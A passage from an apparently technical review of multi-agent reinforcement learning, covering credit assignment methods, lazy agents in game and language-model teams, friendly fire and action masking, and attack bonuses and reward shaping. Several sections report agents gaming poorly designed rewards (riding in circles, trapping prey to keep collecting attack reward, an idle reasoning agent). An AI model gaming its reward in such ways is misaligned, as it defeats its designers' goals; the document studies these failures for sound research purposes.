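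*Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) found that selfish simulated predators learned to coordinate robustly. Sharing rewards led to free-riding, and coordination stopped improving at a small group size. Shared-reward hunting was also not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one predator could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

This seems to contradict the two-player stag hunts, where sharing reward made cooperation more likely. The results probably differ because a stag hunt fails if either player stays away, whereas a larger pack may catch its prey without one of its members. Free-riding is more attractive when an agent can skip the work and still get most of the reward.

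To find out why an agent is idle, a designer can replay games with the agent's action changed and compare its share of the team's gain with what it loses by helping. If its share is larger, the reward already favours helping, and a clearer learning signal may be enough. If its loss is larger, the designer has to change how the team shares rewards or losses.

Researchers often call idle teammates "lazy agents", whatever the cause. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) attributes the problem to partial observability. An agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and connect the reward with whatever it was doing at the time.

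### Ways to assign credit

Several methods give each agent a more specific signal than the team's reward. As an example, take two agents that can each guard a pool or gather food, with these team rewards:

| | B gathers | B guards |
|---|---|---|
| A gathers | 4 | 10 |
| A guards | 10 | 6 |

Suppose that A guards and B gathers, so the team receives 10 points.

An agent's **difference reward** is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Suppose A guards while B gathers, and together they earn 10 points. If B would have earned 2 points by gathering alone, A's difference reward is 8. If A would have earned nothing by guarding alone, B's is 10. The two add up to more than 10 because each agent's contribution depends on the other's. When agents do not affect each other and the team's reward is the sum of their individual rewards, each agent's difference reward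 equals its own reward, with no noise from teammates.

The designer needs the reward formula or a simulator to work out what would have happened. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that every agent requires a separate simulation. With 128 agents, each situation requires 128 extra simulations.

**Counterfactual baselines.** The same paper introduced COMA, which replaces the extra simulations with a centralized critic. This is a network that sees the full state and every agent's action during training and predicts the team's return. COMA compares the action that A took with the average over all of A's possible actions, while B's action stays fixed:

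credit for A = Q(A's action, B's action) − Σ P(a) × Q(a, B's action)

Here Q is the predicted return, and P(a) is the probability that A's policy gives to action a. If each agent guards with probability 0.25, A's baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, so A gets a credit of 4.5 for guarding. B's baseline is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9, so B gets a credit of 1 for gathering. If B had also been guarding, A's credit for guarding would have been −3.

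*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a way to compute difference rewards from a learned critic. The accuracy of the credit therefore depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions, including those for actions that agents rarely take. With five actions each, four agents have 625 possible combinations of actions and eight have 390,625.

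Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition networks (VDN) learn a value for each agent's action so that the values add up to the team's return. Each agent can then pick its own best action, because maximising every part of a sum also maximises the total. Training needs only the team reward and the agents' own observations and actions.

VDN fails in the example. If agents try all four combinations equally often, the closest fit gives each agent 4.25 for guarding and 3.25 for gathering. Both then guard, and the team gets 6 points instead of 10. QMIX, a later method, can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, as long as a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. Unlike VDN, it can represent a fight that succeeds only if both agents attack, but it can't represent the guarding example, where guarding helps if the other agent gathers and hurts if it also guards.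 QMIX also needs the full state during training.

**A centralized value function.** MAPPO extends the PPO algorithm with a critic that usually predicts the team's return from the full state. This removes noise that the state explains, such as when a teammate is already close to death. In the example with agents A and B, the predicted return is 6.375, so after earning 10 points each agent receives a credit of about 3.6 (10 − 6.375). MAPPO does not separate A's contribution from B's.

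COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO all assume that a designer can train the team together, and they let agents act on their own observations after training. When teams compete, the designer can apply these methods within each team and treat the rivals as part of the environment, but the rivals' learning then makes training the critic less stable.

In Neural MMO, the simplest improvement may be to keep the information the environment already supplies about each agent. The game records which agent died, so a designer does not have to infer individual deaths from a team average. Credit assignment methods are still useful for indirect effects, such as protecting a teammate.

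### How well the remedies hold up

Shared reward does not always harm learning. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared individual and team rewards in a two-player version of Space Invaders, repeating each experiment five times. Team rewards did not noticeably harm independent learners and had little effect on MAPPO. But this was an easy case because there were only two agents, both could see the whole game, and each could score well without coordinating.

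In a predator-prey game, Lee and colleagues found that independent learners performed well individually but failed to learn to cooperate with their allies.

MAPPO's advantage can also disappear as teams grow. Yang and Liu trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers and compared MAPPO with IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Agents | Yang and Liu's method | MAPPO | IPPO |
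|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

All three methods performed about equally with two agents. With ten agents, MAPPO did no better than IPPO, although both had trained 2.5 times as long as the new method.

The new method also guides agents with a mathematical model of an efficient system, such as one with balanced server loads. Each agent learns whether its action moved the system towards that state, and the noise in this guidance hardly grows with the number of agents. The method worked with up to 1,500 agents. However, it needs a reliable model of a good outcome, and none is available for a survival game whose enemies keep learning.

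Yang and Liu also argue that difference rewards, COMA and QMIX still have noise that grows with team size, but they did not include these methods in the comparison. The claim is too broad, because difference rewards remove the noise completely in the simple case where agents contribute independently. It is more plausible for learned estimates and for teams in which every agent affects all the others.

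### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Teams of language models can develop the same problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns and share weights but have different instructions. Both learn from a reward for the final answer.

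After training, the reasoning agent often left its turns blank or copied the planner. To measure its influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero during training, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent afterwards, a difference of only three problems. The loss of influence is therefore much stronger evidence of laziness than the drop in accuracy.

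Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one can get three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. This explanation works only for successful conversations, because the formula would penalise short conversations more after a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues claim that short conversations have an advantage in that case too.

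This cause differs from free-riding because the reasoning agent avoids no individual penalty by staying idle, and from noise because a larger sample would not remove the bias towards short conversations.

The researchers removed the division by turns, gave credit for messages that influenced later ones, and trained the reasoning agent to discard earlier work when a fresh start would help. They tested the result on seven sets of maths problems with a model of 7 billion parameters:

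| Training method | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.08 |
| ReMA | 51.97 |
| ReMA with all three changes | 58.43 |

The full method scored 52.34 per cent on OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets. Accuracy dropped to 47.85 per cent when the researchers restored the division by turns, and to 45.31 per cent when they removed the credit for influence, so correcting the formula was not enough on its own. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

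Influence is also an imperfect measure of contribution, since a misleading message can change a teammate's answer for the worse. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies a similar team, in which a "Thinker" proposes reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. Its method, CCPO, replaces the shared final reward with counterfactual credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, rates CCPO as only a partial solution for long tasks and does not list it among the methods that deal with partial observability.

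## Deciding whether teammates can attack each other

Under a shared reward, every death on a team lowers each member's reward, including deaths caused by teammates. Teammates are likely to kill each other early in training, when agents have not yet learned whom to attack. A designer can prevent this by blocking attacks between teammates, but then cannot tell whether the agents would have spared each other.

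### Friendly fire in early learning

In the 2021 version of Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues let agents attack any agent in view, including teammates. An untrained policy picks its targets almost at random. If eight teammates start on the same tile and one opponent comes into view, a random attack by one of them hits a teammate 7 times in 8. If 128 agents in teams of eight started at random places instead, only about 5.5 per cent of an agent's neighbours would be teammates.

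Suppose also that every attack kills, that dying carries a penalty of 1, and that each member of a team of eight receives the team's average reward. A teammate's death then lowers every member's reward by 1/8, while an opponent's death doesn't directly change it. Random attacks kill seven teammates for each opponent, so they raise the team's reward only if each opponent's death later saves more than seven lives in the team of eight.

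The agents can reduce these losses by choosing better targets or by attacking less. Attacking less is easier to learn because it doesn't require telling teammates from opponents, but it also gives an agent less of the experience it needs to improve its aim. If the probability of attacking falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the agent sees the results of one-fiftieth as many attacks.

In Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, agents have learned to avoid blowing themselves up by never placing a bomb, which leaves them no means of destroying their opponents (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018, *Pommerman*). In the game's team mode, two teams of two play on an 11 by 11 board. An agent can move, wait or place a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and destroys every agent within reach, including its owner and the owner's teammate.

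Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that, on a typical starting board, an agent that places a bomb and then moves at random dies in the explosion about 40 per cent of the time. The chance of surviving eight such bombs is 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent. In a narrow corridor, only one of nearly two million possible sequences of moves may be safe.

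The researchers then trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved. After 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, the agents had not won once. When a program removed the actions that would certainly kill the agent taking them, the agents learned to win, both alone and in teams of two. This shows that a dangerous side effect can keep agents from learning an attack they need. The researchers counted agents killed by their own bombs, so the study does not measure friendly fire.

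### Changing the rule, masking the action or penalizing it

A designer can change the game so that attacks on teammates have no effect, use an action mask to stop agents from choosing them, or allow them and subtract reward. In the example with eight teammates and one opponent, these choices affect random attacks as follows:

| Method | What happens to random attacks | What the designer must provide |
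|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7 in 8 hit a teammate | Nothing |
| Changed rule | 7 in 8 have no effect | A change to the combat rules |
| Mask | All hit the opponent | A list of permitted targets at each step |
| Penalty | 7 in 8 hit a teammate and cost reward | A suitable penalty |

Changing the rule prevents attacks from damaging teammates, but the agent still has to learn that most of its attacks are wasted. It has some incentive to aim at opponents instead, because a wasted attack is a missed chance to hit one. But when no opponent is in reach, attacking a teammate carries no penalty, so the agent has no incentive to stop.

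A penalty keeps the choice real, but its size is hard to set. In their Pommerman experiments, Gao and colleagues gave an agent 0.5 points for killing an opponent and took away 0.5 for killing a teammate. With the same values in the example above, a random attack that kills would bring

1/8 × 0.5 − 7/8 × 0.5 = −0.375 points

on average, so agents would again have reason to stop attacking. Random attacks break even only if the penalty is one-seventh of the bonus. A penalty that small may not deter an agent that can take its teammate's food.

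The designer also has to know who caused the death. In Pommerman, players see only part of the board and generally cannot tell who placed a bomb. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) penalized agents 0.5 points for any teammate's death, whatever the cause. It also barred an agent from placing a bomb when its distance from its teammate was less than their combined blast strength, which is 4 at the start of a game. The team came second among learning agents in a 2018 competition, but the researchers did not test how much the teammate rule contributed. In Neural MMO, each attack specifies a target, which makes it much easier to penalize the right agent.

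### How a mask affects learning

A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ).

Before action scores are converted into probabilities, a mask replaces the score of a forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and the remaining probabilities grow so that they still add up to 1.

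*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1. The agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The gradient determines which way each score moves and how strongly.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
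| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with action 3 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the correct gradient for the masked policy. Masking either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and the algorithm can differentiate both. The gradient for a forbidden action's score is zero, so the algorithm never adjusts that score directly. If action 3 is an attack on a teammate, the agent does not learn that the attack is harmful. The attack's score can still change, because the actions share most of the network's weights and training on the other actions changes those weights.

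The algorithm has to apply the mask when it updates the policy as well as when the agent acts. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that left it out of the update, and on their largest map the agent took 49 per cent of the training time to master the task, compared with 18 per cent when the mask was applied in both places. The agent also needs an option to attack nobody. Otherwise, if only teammates are in view and the mask gives them all the same large negative score, softmax makes them equally likely targets.

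The mask should also cover targets. *Gym-μRTS*, a 2021 study of a simple real-time strategy game, found that masking all invalid choices improved performance considerably, while masking only part of each action had little effect.

Huang and Ontañón used the same game to compare masks with penalties. Their agent controlled a base and a worker and earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it home. At each step it had to select a unit, and most selections were invalid. On a 24 by 24 map, it could usually command only two of 576 positions. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. They also trained agents with a mask and removed it for the evaluation. Each score is an average over four training runs:

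| Map | With mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The largest penalty earned almost nothing on any map, because it discouraged agents from exploring. On the three larger maps, no penalty worked.

Huang and Ontañón note that agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully to some extent without it, and did much better on the larger maps than agents trained with penalties. But the agents had become good at harvesting without learning to avoid the choices that the mask had blocked. On the 16 by 16 map, they selected a unit they could not command about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Agents trained with a mask that blocks attacks on teammates might likewise attack them once the mask is removed.

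These numbers do not predict how often agents would attack teammates, because the experiment had only one learning agent and an invalid command only wasted a turn. Masking invalid commands leaves the game unchanged, since the game would have rejected them anyway. An attack on a teammate is a valid move with consequences, so masking it rules out some strategies and may change which one is best.

### Meta MMO's team wrapper

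*Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* introduces Meta MMO, an extension of Neural MMO that sets team rules in a wrapper, a layer of code around the game. In the core game, teammates can kill each other and agents cannot see who is on their team. The wrapper masks attacks on teammates and labels each visible agent by team. It can also start a whole team on the same tile at the edge of the map. Each agent receives a reward for the team's task in addition to its individual reward.

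According to the paper, attacks on teammates "could delay learning" in earlier versions, and the labels increased coordination. Both claims are plausible, but the paper does not report a run without the mask or one without the labels. Its training curves, from five random seeds, compare agents trained on one minigame with agents trained on several, so they do not isolate either effect.

The mask and the labels also overlap, since both can keep an agent from attacking its teammates. An agent with only the mask can't attack them, but it doesn't know who they are, so it can't tell whether to approach a stranger or run away. If it has only the labels, it can identify its teammates but must learn not to attack them. Separating the two effects would take four versions (both, neither, and each alone), as with the ban and the attack bonus in the 2021 experiment.

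Meta MMO's baseline configuration complicates the claim about delayed learning, because nobody can attack a new agent for the first 20 steps. This protects teammates when they are most crowded, even without a mask. But the protection may end too soon. An agent that moves at random on open ground is typically only about four tiles from its starting point after 20 steps, so most of its teammates would still be in view. A designer who wants to measure the mask's effect should keep this period the same in all versions.

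### What the restriction hides

Suppose agent A is starving and its teammate B is standing next to it with plenty of food. Under the 2019 rules, A could attack B and take some of B's food. If A doesn't attack, this may be evidence of restraint. If B stays within reach of A although A has attacked others, this may be evidence of trust. When a mask blocks the attack, A has no choice and B is in no danger from A, so the same behaviour isn't evidence of restraint or trust.

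The same problem affects how to interpret formations. In Sandwich, a Meta MMO minigame without foraging, teams of 16 fight each other and computer-controlled characters. The trained agents moved in tight groups, which was a sensible tactic, but the mask had removed one of its risks by preventing crowded teammates from hitting each other. In the 2021 experiment, the ban on fighting teammates likewise made it safe for partners to stay close.

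Whether it matters if teammates can attack each other depends on what the designer wants to study. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests how well units coordinate in battles against a scripted army. All agents receive the same team reward and can attack only enemies. In one battle, two units face 64 enemies, and each has a separate attack action for every enemy but none for its partner. This restriction makes sense for a test of tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), another StarCraft II benchmark, the five friendly units can also attack only enemies.

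A simple test of whether agents refrain from attacking teammates won't work on agents from these environments, because their networks have no output for attacking a teammate. A designer would have to add one and train it. A mask like Meta MMO's leaves the output in place, so the test is possible.

Agents in Pommerman can kill their teammates, so an agent can show care by not placing a bomb when its teammate is in range. But a teammate's death may be an accident, since a bomb explodes ten steps after it is placed and another player may kick it elsewhere in the meantime. Teammates also win or lose together, so they gain little from killing each other. Avoiding friendly fire is therefore mostly a matter of skill. Games in which agents can profit from betraying partners they have chosen are a stricter test of trust.

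### Testing agents without the restriction

For a first test, the designer trains agents with the mask, stops all learning, and then lets them play without the mask. The test should count attacks on teammates only when both a teammate and an opponent are within reach. Otherwise, a low count might just mean that the team had spread out.

The rate of attacks on teammates has to be compared with chance. If three teammates and two opponents are within reach, random targeting would hit a teammate 60 per cent of the time. Calculating this percentage for each recorded attack and averaging the results gives the expected rate for an agent with no preference. The designer should also compare targets with similar health at similar distances, because an agent that prefers weak targets may spare its teammates only while they are strong.

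Recording the scores that the network gives to masked attacks during ordinary games lets the designer calculate how likely each attack would have been without the mask. The designer still needs to run games without the mask, because a single attack can change the rest of the game.

A high rate of attacks on teammates would not prove that the agents are treacherous. The masked scores received no direct training, so they may be high only because nothing lowered them. A second test should therefore let agents experience the consequences of attacking teammates. In their Skynet paper, Gao and colleagues suggested removing the filter once agents have basic skills, so that it no longer biases their strategy, but they did not try this.

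One way to remove a mask gradually is to subtract a number m from the score of every teammate and reduce m during training. If all scores are otherwise equal, seven teammates and one opponent are in view, and the agent attacks, it hits a teammate with probability

7e⁻ᵐ / (7e⁻ᵐ + 1).

This is 1.7 per cent at m = 6, 11 per cent at m = 4, 49 per cent at m = 2 and 87.5 per cent at m = 0. Unlike a full mask, a moderate m leaves a usable gradient, so the agent can learn from its occasional attacks on teammates before they become common. Where m is still large, this learning is slow because such attacks are rare.

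The designer can then compare four groups with the same total training: agents that keep the mask until the evaluation, agents that lose it gradually, agents that lose it suddenly halfway through, and agents that never had it. All four should play the evaluation games without a mask, and each group needs several independent training runs. The designer also has to count attacks on opponents. If attacks on teammates fall while attacks on opponents continue, the agents have learned to tell teammates from opponents. If both fall, the agents may have given up fighting, as the Pommerman agents gave up bombs. If attacks on teammates stay common, either the agents can't recognize their teammates or the reward favours attacking them.

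How much reward teammates share determines how demanding a test of restraint is. With full sharing and a penalty only for dying, an agent gains nothing by killing a healthy teammate to save itself, because one death replaces another. In a team of four with a team spirit of 0.5, an agent gains if killing a teammate that would otherwise survive lowers its own risk of death by more than 20 percentage points. Scarce food can create such a situation. A designer who wants to test restraint should include this situation, but first remove any penalty for killing teammates, since otherwise the agents may only be avoiding the penalty.

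## Adding a reward for attacking

Agents that are banned from attacking teammates can still attack everyone else, but they may never learn to. In their 2021 team experiment, Suarez and colleagues therefore gave agents an auxiliary reward for attacks. This reward can get agents to try fights they would otherwise avoid, but it can also teach them to fight when fighting shortens their lives.

### Why a survival reward may not be enough

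In the 2021 runs without teams, agents learned to fight from a survival reward alone. Suarez and colleagues report that agents on small maps killed one other agent each on average. But those agents could also gain skill levels and armour from combat, which the team run left out. The shared reward in the team run also made it harder to detect what one agent's fight had achieved.

The benefit of a fight also comes late. Suppose killing a rival raises an agent's immediate risk of death by 10 percentage points but leaves more food, which lowers its risk of starving 100 steps later by 20 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 100 steps away counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so the agent loses 0.10 and gains about 0.07. A discount factor above about 0.993 would make this fight worthwhile without any bonus.

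Fleeing is easier to learn than a joint attack, because one agent can do it alone and may benefit within a few steps. If two untrained teammates each attack in 5 per cent of steps and pick one of two targets at random, they attack the same target in the same step about once in 800 steps. The 2021 agents that could fight lived for only about 50 steps. As in a stag hunt, an agent gains little by attacking until a partner reliably joins in.

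A bonus for each hit is useful early in training because it arrives immediately and doesn't depend on a partner. But the designer has to decide how large it should be.

### How much risk a bonus makes worthwhile

Suppose that each hit earns 0.1 points, an agent lands five hits in a fight, and dying costs 1 point. The agent earns 0.5 points, so the fight pays if it adds less than 50 percentage points to the agent's risk of death. In a team of four, the limit depends on which rewards the teammates share:

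| Penalty for deaths | Attack bonus | Added risk of death up to which the fight pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 50% |
| Team average | Private | Any risk |
| Team average | Team average | 50% |
| Private | Team average | 12.5% |

When teammates average their penalties for dying but keep their own bonuses, an agent's death lowers its reward by only 0.25 points, half of what it gains from five hits. The agent then comes out ahead by making those hits even if it is certain to die. To restore the 50 per cent limit, the designer would have to cut the bonus to 0.025 per hit.

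This mismatch can also lead agents to act against their team's interest. Suppose a fight adds 80 percentage points to the risk of death of each agent that joins. An agent that joins gains 0.5 from its hits and loses 0.2 (0.8/4) from its own added risk of death, for a net gain of 0.3. If all four join, each gains 0.5 from its hits but loses 0.8 from the team's deaths, so each ends up 0.3 worse off than if they had all stayed away.

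Suarez and colleagues do not say whether attackers kept the bonus or shared it with their team, so any row of the table with a shared death penalty could describe their experiment. Their code sample for team spirit covers only deaths. Adding a private bonus to it would raise the limit in this example to 80 per cent at a team spirit of 0.5, and would remove the limit at a team spirit above two-thirds.

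Discounting makes fights even more attractive. An agent that expects to die in 52 steps has a return of about −0.59. Dying now lowers it to −1, a loss of 0.41, which is less than the 0.5 points from five hits. So a bonus smaller than the penalty for dying can still outweigh the value of staying alive a little longer. But an agent that expected more bonuses later would lose those too, so a fatal fight might not be worthwhile for it.

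### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

Adding rewards to guide learning, known as reward shaping, has a long record of unintended results. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote researchers who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Another lecture, *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), describes a robot footballer that received a reward for getting the ball. It kept touching the ball and never tried to score.

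Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be high in promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. An agent that moves to a better state gains reward, and it loses that reward if it moves back.

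Over a whole life, these extra rewards almost entirely cancel. The potential of each state appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end of the life, the discounted sum is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀).

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent can't influence it. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. It can still speed up learning, because the agent gets earlier feedback on its progress.

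With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The guarantee therefore concerns Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Each agent can have its own potential:

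Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and applies the same cancellation to agent i.

A game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a game where the first of two agents could choose a safe outcome worth 9 points. Otherwise, the agents received 10 points if they then picked the same action and lost 10 if they didn't. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times:

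| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The 10-point outcome in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favoured matching actions | The 10-point outcome in 100% |
| Potential that favoured mismatched actions | The safe outcome, and never the 10-point one |
| Fixed bonuses, including 30 for a mismatch | Mismatched actions |

The misleading potential led agents to the safe outcome but couldn't make a mismatch worthwhile. The fixed bonus did make it worthwhile, because a mismatch then earned 30 − 10 = 20 points. In a survival game, attacking together can resemble the 10-point outcome, and fleeing can resemble the safe one. If attacking together is already an equilibrium, a good potential can help agents find it.

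The guarantee applies to the game's equilibria, and a neural network may not reach any of them. It also requires shaping and learning to use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* (2020) reports experiments that used 1.0 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning. The guarantee no longer applied, but the mismatch made little practical difference there.

### Why a bonus per hit has no such guarantee

Suppose agent A hits an opponent, backs off until the opponent has recovered, and hits it again. Each cycle returns the fight to the same state but earns A another 0.1 points. Under potential-based shaping, such a loop can't earn anything. For example, if the potential Φ is 0.1 for each hit's worth of health the opponent is missing, then, ignoring discounting, A gains 0.1 when it lands the hit and loses 0.1 as the opponent heals.

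If A kills the opponent with five hits, the potential rises to 0.5 and stays there until A's own life ends. A then loses the 0.5, because the potential must return to zero. With discounting, A also loses 0.005 per step until then, and the discounted total still comes to zero. The shaping reward therefore encourages A to try the fight, but can't make it worthwhile in the long run if it doesn't help A survive. Giving A a bonus for each hit can make such a fight worthwhile, because A keeps the bonus.

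Preventing regeneration would stop the loop but wouldn't restore the guarantee. Five hits would still earn 0.5 points, and an agent could still trade its life for those points. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that any shaping reward based on the states before and after a move may change the equilibria of some game if it isn't potential-based. A small bonus may still be harmless in Neural MMO, but the designer has to test that.

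*ARMS* (2026), a method for generating shaping rewards automatically, relies on a theorem with a different condition. If an agent's new reward ranks all possible courses of a game in the same order as the old one, the agent's best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. A bonus per hit fails this condition too, since it can rank a short life with many hits above a long one with none. The theorem also covers only deterministic games. When chance affects the outcome, an agent has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, so its choice can change if the new reward keeps their order but changes the distances between them. Neural MMO's attacks can miss, so the theorem wouldn't apply there even if the bonus preserved the order.

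### Attack rewards in MAgent

MAgent is a platform for grid-world games that can hold up to a million simple agents. Its battle game pits two armies against each other, and Farama Foundation's *Battle*, the documentation for the current version, lists these default rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Killing an opponent | 5 |
| Attacking anything | −0.1 |
| Attacking an opponent | 0.2 extra |
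| Dying | −0.1 |
| Each step | −0.005 |

After the attack penalty, a hit therefore earns 0.1 points, the same amount an agent loses by dying. Agents still have a reason to stay alive, because dead agents can't earn more, but the penalty for dying hardly matters. All rewards go to individual agents, which the documentation gives as a reason coordination is difficult.

The large reward for a kill discourages agents from keeping an opponent alive to collect more attack bonuses. An agent has 10 health points, loses 2 per hit and recovers 0.1 per turn. Over a full game of 1,000 turns, it recovers 100 health points, enough for 50 extra hits, which earn the attacker a total reward of 5. A kill earns the same reward at once and lets the attacker move on to another opponent. If recovery were faster or the reward for killing were smaller, the attacker might do better to spare its victim.

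In Pursuit, another MAgent game, predators earned reward for attacking prey. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports that predators learned to surround and trap prey with nearby teammates, after which they could collect reward at every step. The paper presents this as local cooperation, and the predators did have to coordinate to surround the prey. But the behaviour also let them keep collecting the attack reward indefinitely, which would have been a failure if the designer had wanted the prey eliminated.

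In the battle game, armies of hundreds of agents learned encirclement and guerrilla tactics through self-play. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the agents used these tactics or what happened without the attack reward, so their short demonstration paper is weak evidence that the reward helps.

Later studies have mostly compared algorithms under the default rewards. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained armies of 64 to collect reward but tested them on destroying the opposing army. *SCoUT* (2026) used the same rewards with 20 to 100 agents per team. When every algorithm receives the same attack bonus, the results can't show whether the bonus helped.

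The bonus's effect also depends on whether agents can hit their teammates. In Battle, attacks on teammates have no effect. Farama Foundation's *Combined Arms* uses the same rewards but lets agents hit their own side. Since attacking a teammate brings a 0.1 penalty and no reward, agents have an immediate incentive to aim at opponents. A bonus for attacking any agent, including teammates, would remove that incentive.

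### Learned rewards, team outcomes and one-time achievements

A designer can let training set the size of each auxiliary reward. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) did this for capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags and "tag" opponents. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each of 30 agents had its own weights for converting these points into rewards.

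The agents learned from their weighted rewards while playing in mixed teams. A second, slower process compared their probabilities of winning and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so weights that helped agents win tended to spread. If a high weight on tagging had produced agents that chased opponents and lost, this process would have tended to replace them.

Agents that received only the result of the match learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players, whereas the full system surpassed them. Two trained agents playing as a team captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two humans did. The evolved rewards were probably not the only reason for the full system's better results, because it also had a new memory design and trained many different agents together.

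The agents learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, then stopped doing so midway through training. A permanent bonus for following might have kept them doing it after it had stopped being useful, and a bonus for attacking could have the same effect on attacks. In Neural MMO, a designer could train populations with different attack bonuses and select among them by how long their teams survive, but this would take far more computation than a single run.

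OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) shows that small teams can learn to cooperate from a team outcome, with no attack bonus. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Cooperation was easier to learn in this setting because it had only two teams of up to three agents. Rounds also lasted about a minute, compared with about ten minutes for Neural MMO on small maps, so agents found out much sooner whether a plan had worked.

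Neural MMO also offers an achievement system that rewards each milestone only once per game, so an agent can't collect the same reward in a loop. Suarez and colleagues give as examples a small reward for a first piece of armour, a medium one for defeating three players and a large one for crossing the map. They also expect the system to make the exact point values less important, but they don't test this.

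One-time rewards limit the distortion without removing it. If defeating three players earned 0.5 points and dying carried a 1-point penalty, an agent would still accept an increase of up to 50 percentage points in its risk of dying to reach that milestone. After that, it would have no reason to attack unless doing so helped it survive. Achievement scores can also rise while lifetimes fall. On small maps, neural agents that could fight had an achievement score of 3.35, compared with 2.08 for those that could only forage, although they lived less than half as long.

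### Seven reward schemes compared

Few studies change only the reward and measure how teams behave. A small one comes from a 2026 student-conference paper at Brno University of Technology. Ševčík, in *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two knights and two archers to fight off zombies in a version of the game Knights, Archers and Zombies. Some zombies carried shields that only knights could break. Ševčík trained each scheme five times with MAPPO and evaluated every run over 500 games. Longer games mean that the team held out longer:

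| Scheme | What it rewards or penalizes | Average length in steps | Length if archers can break shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Staying alive; penalty for a teammate's death | 701.1 | 572.9 |
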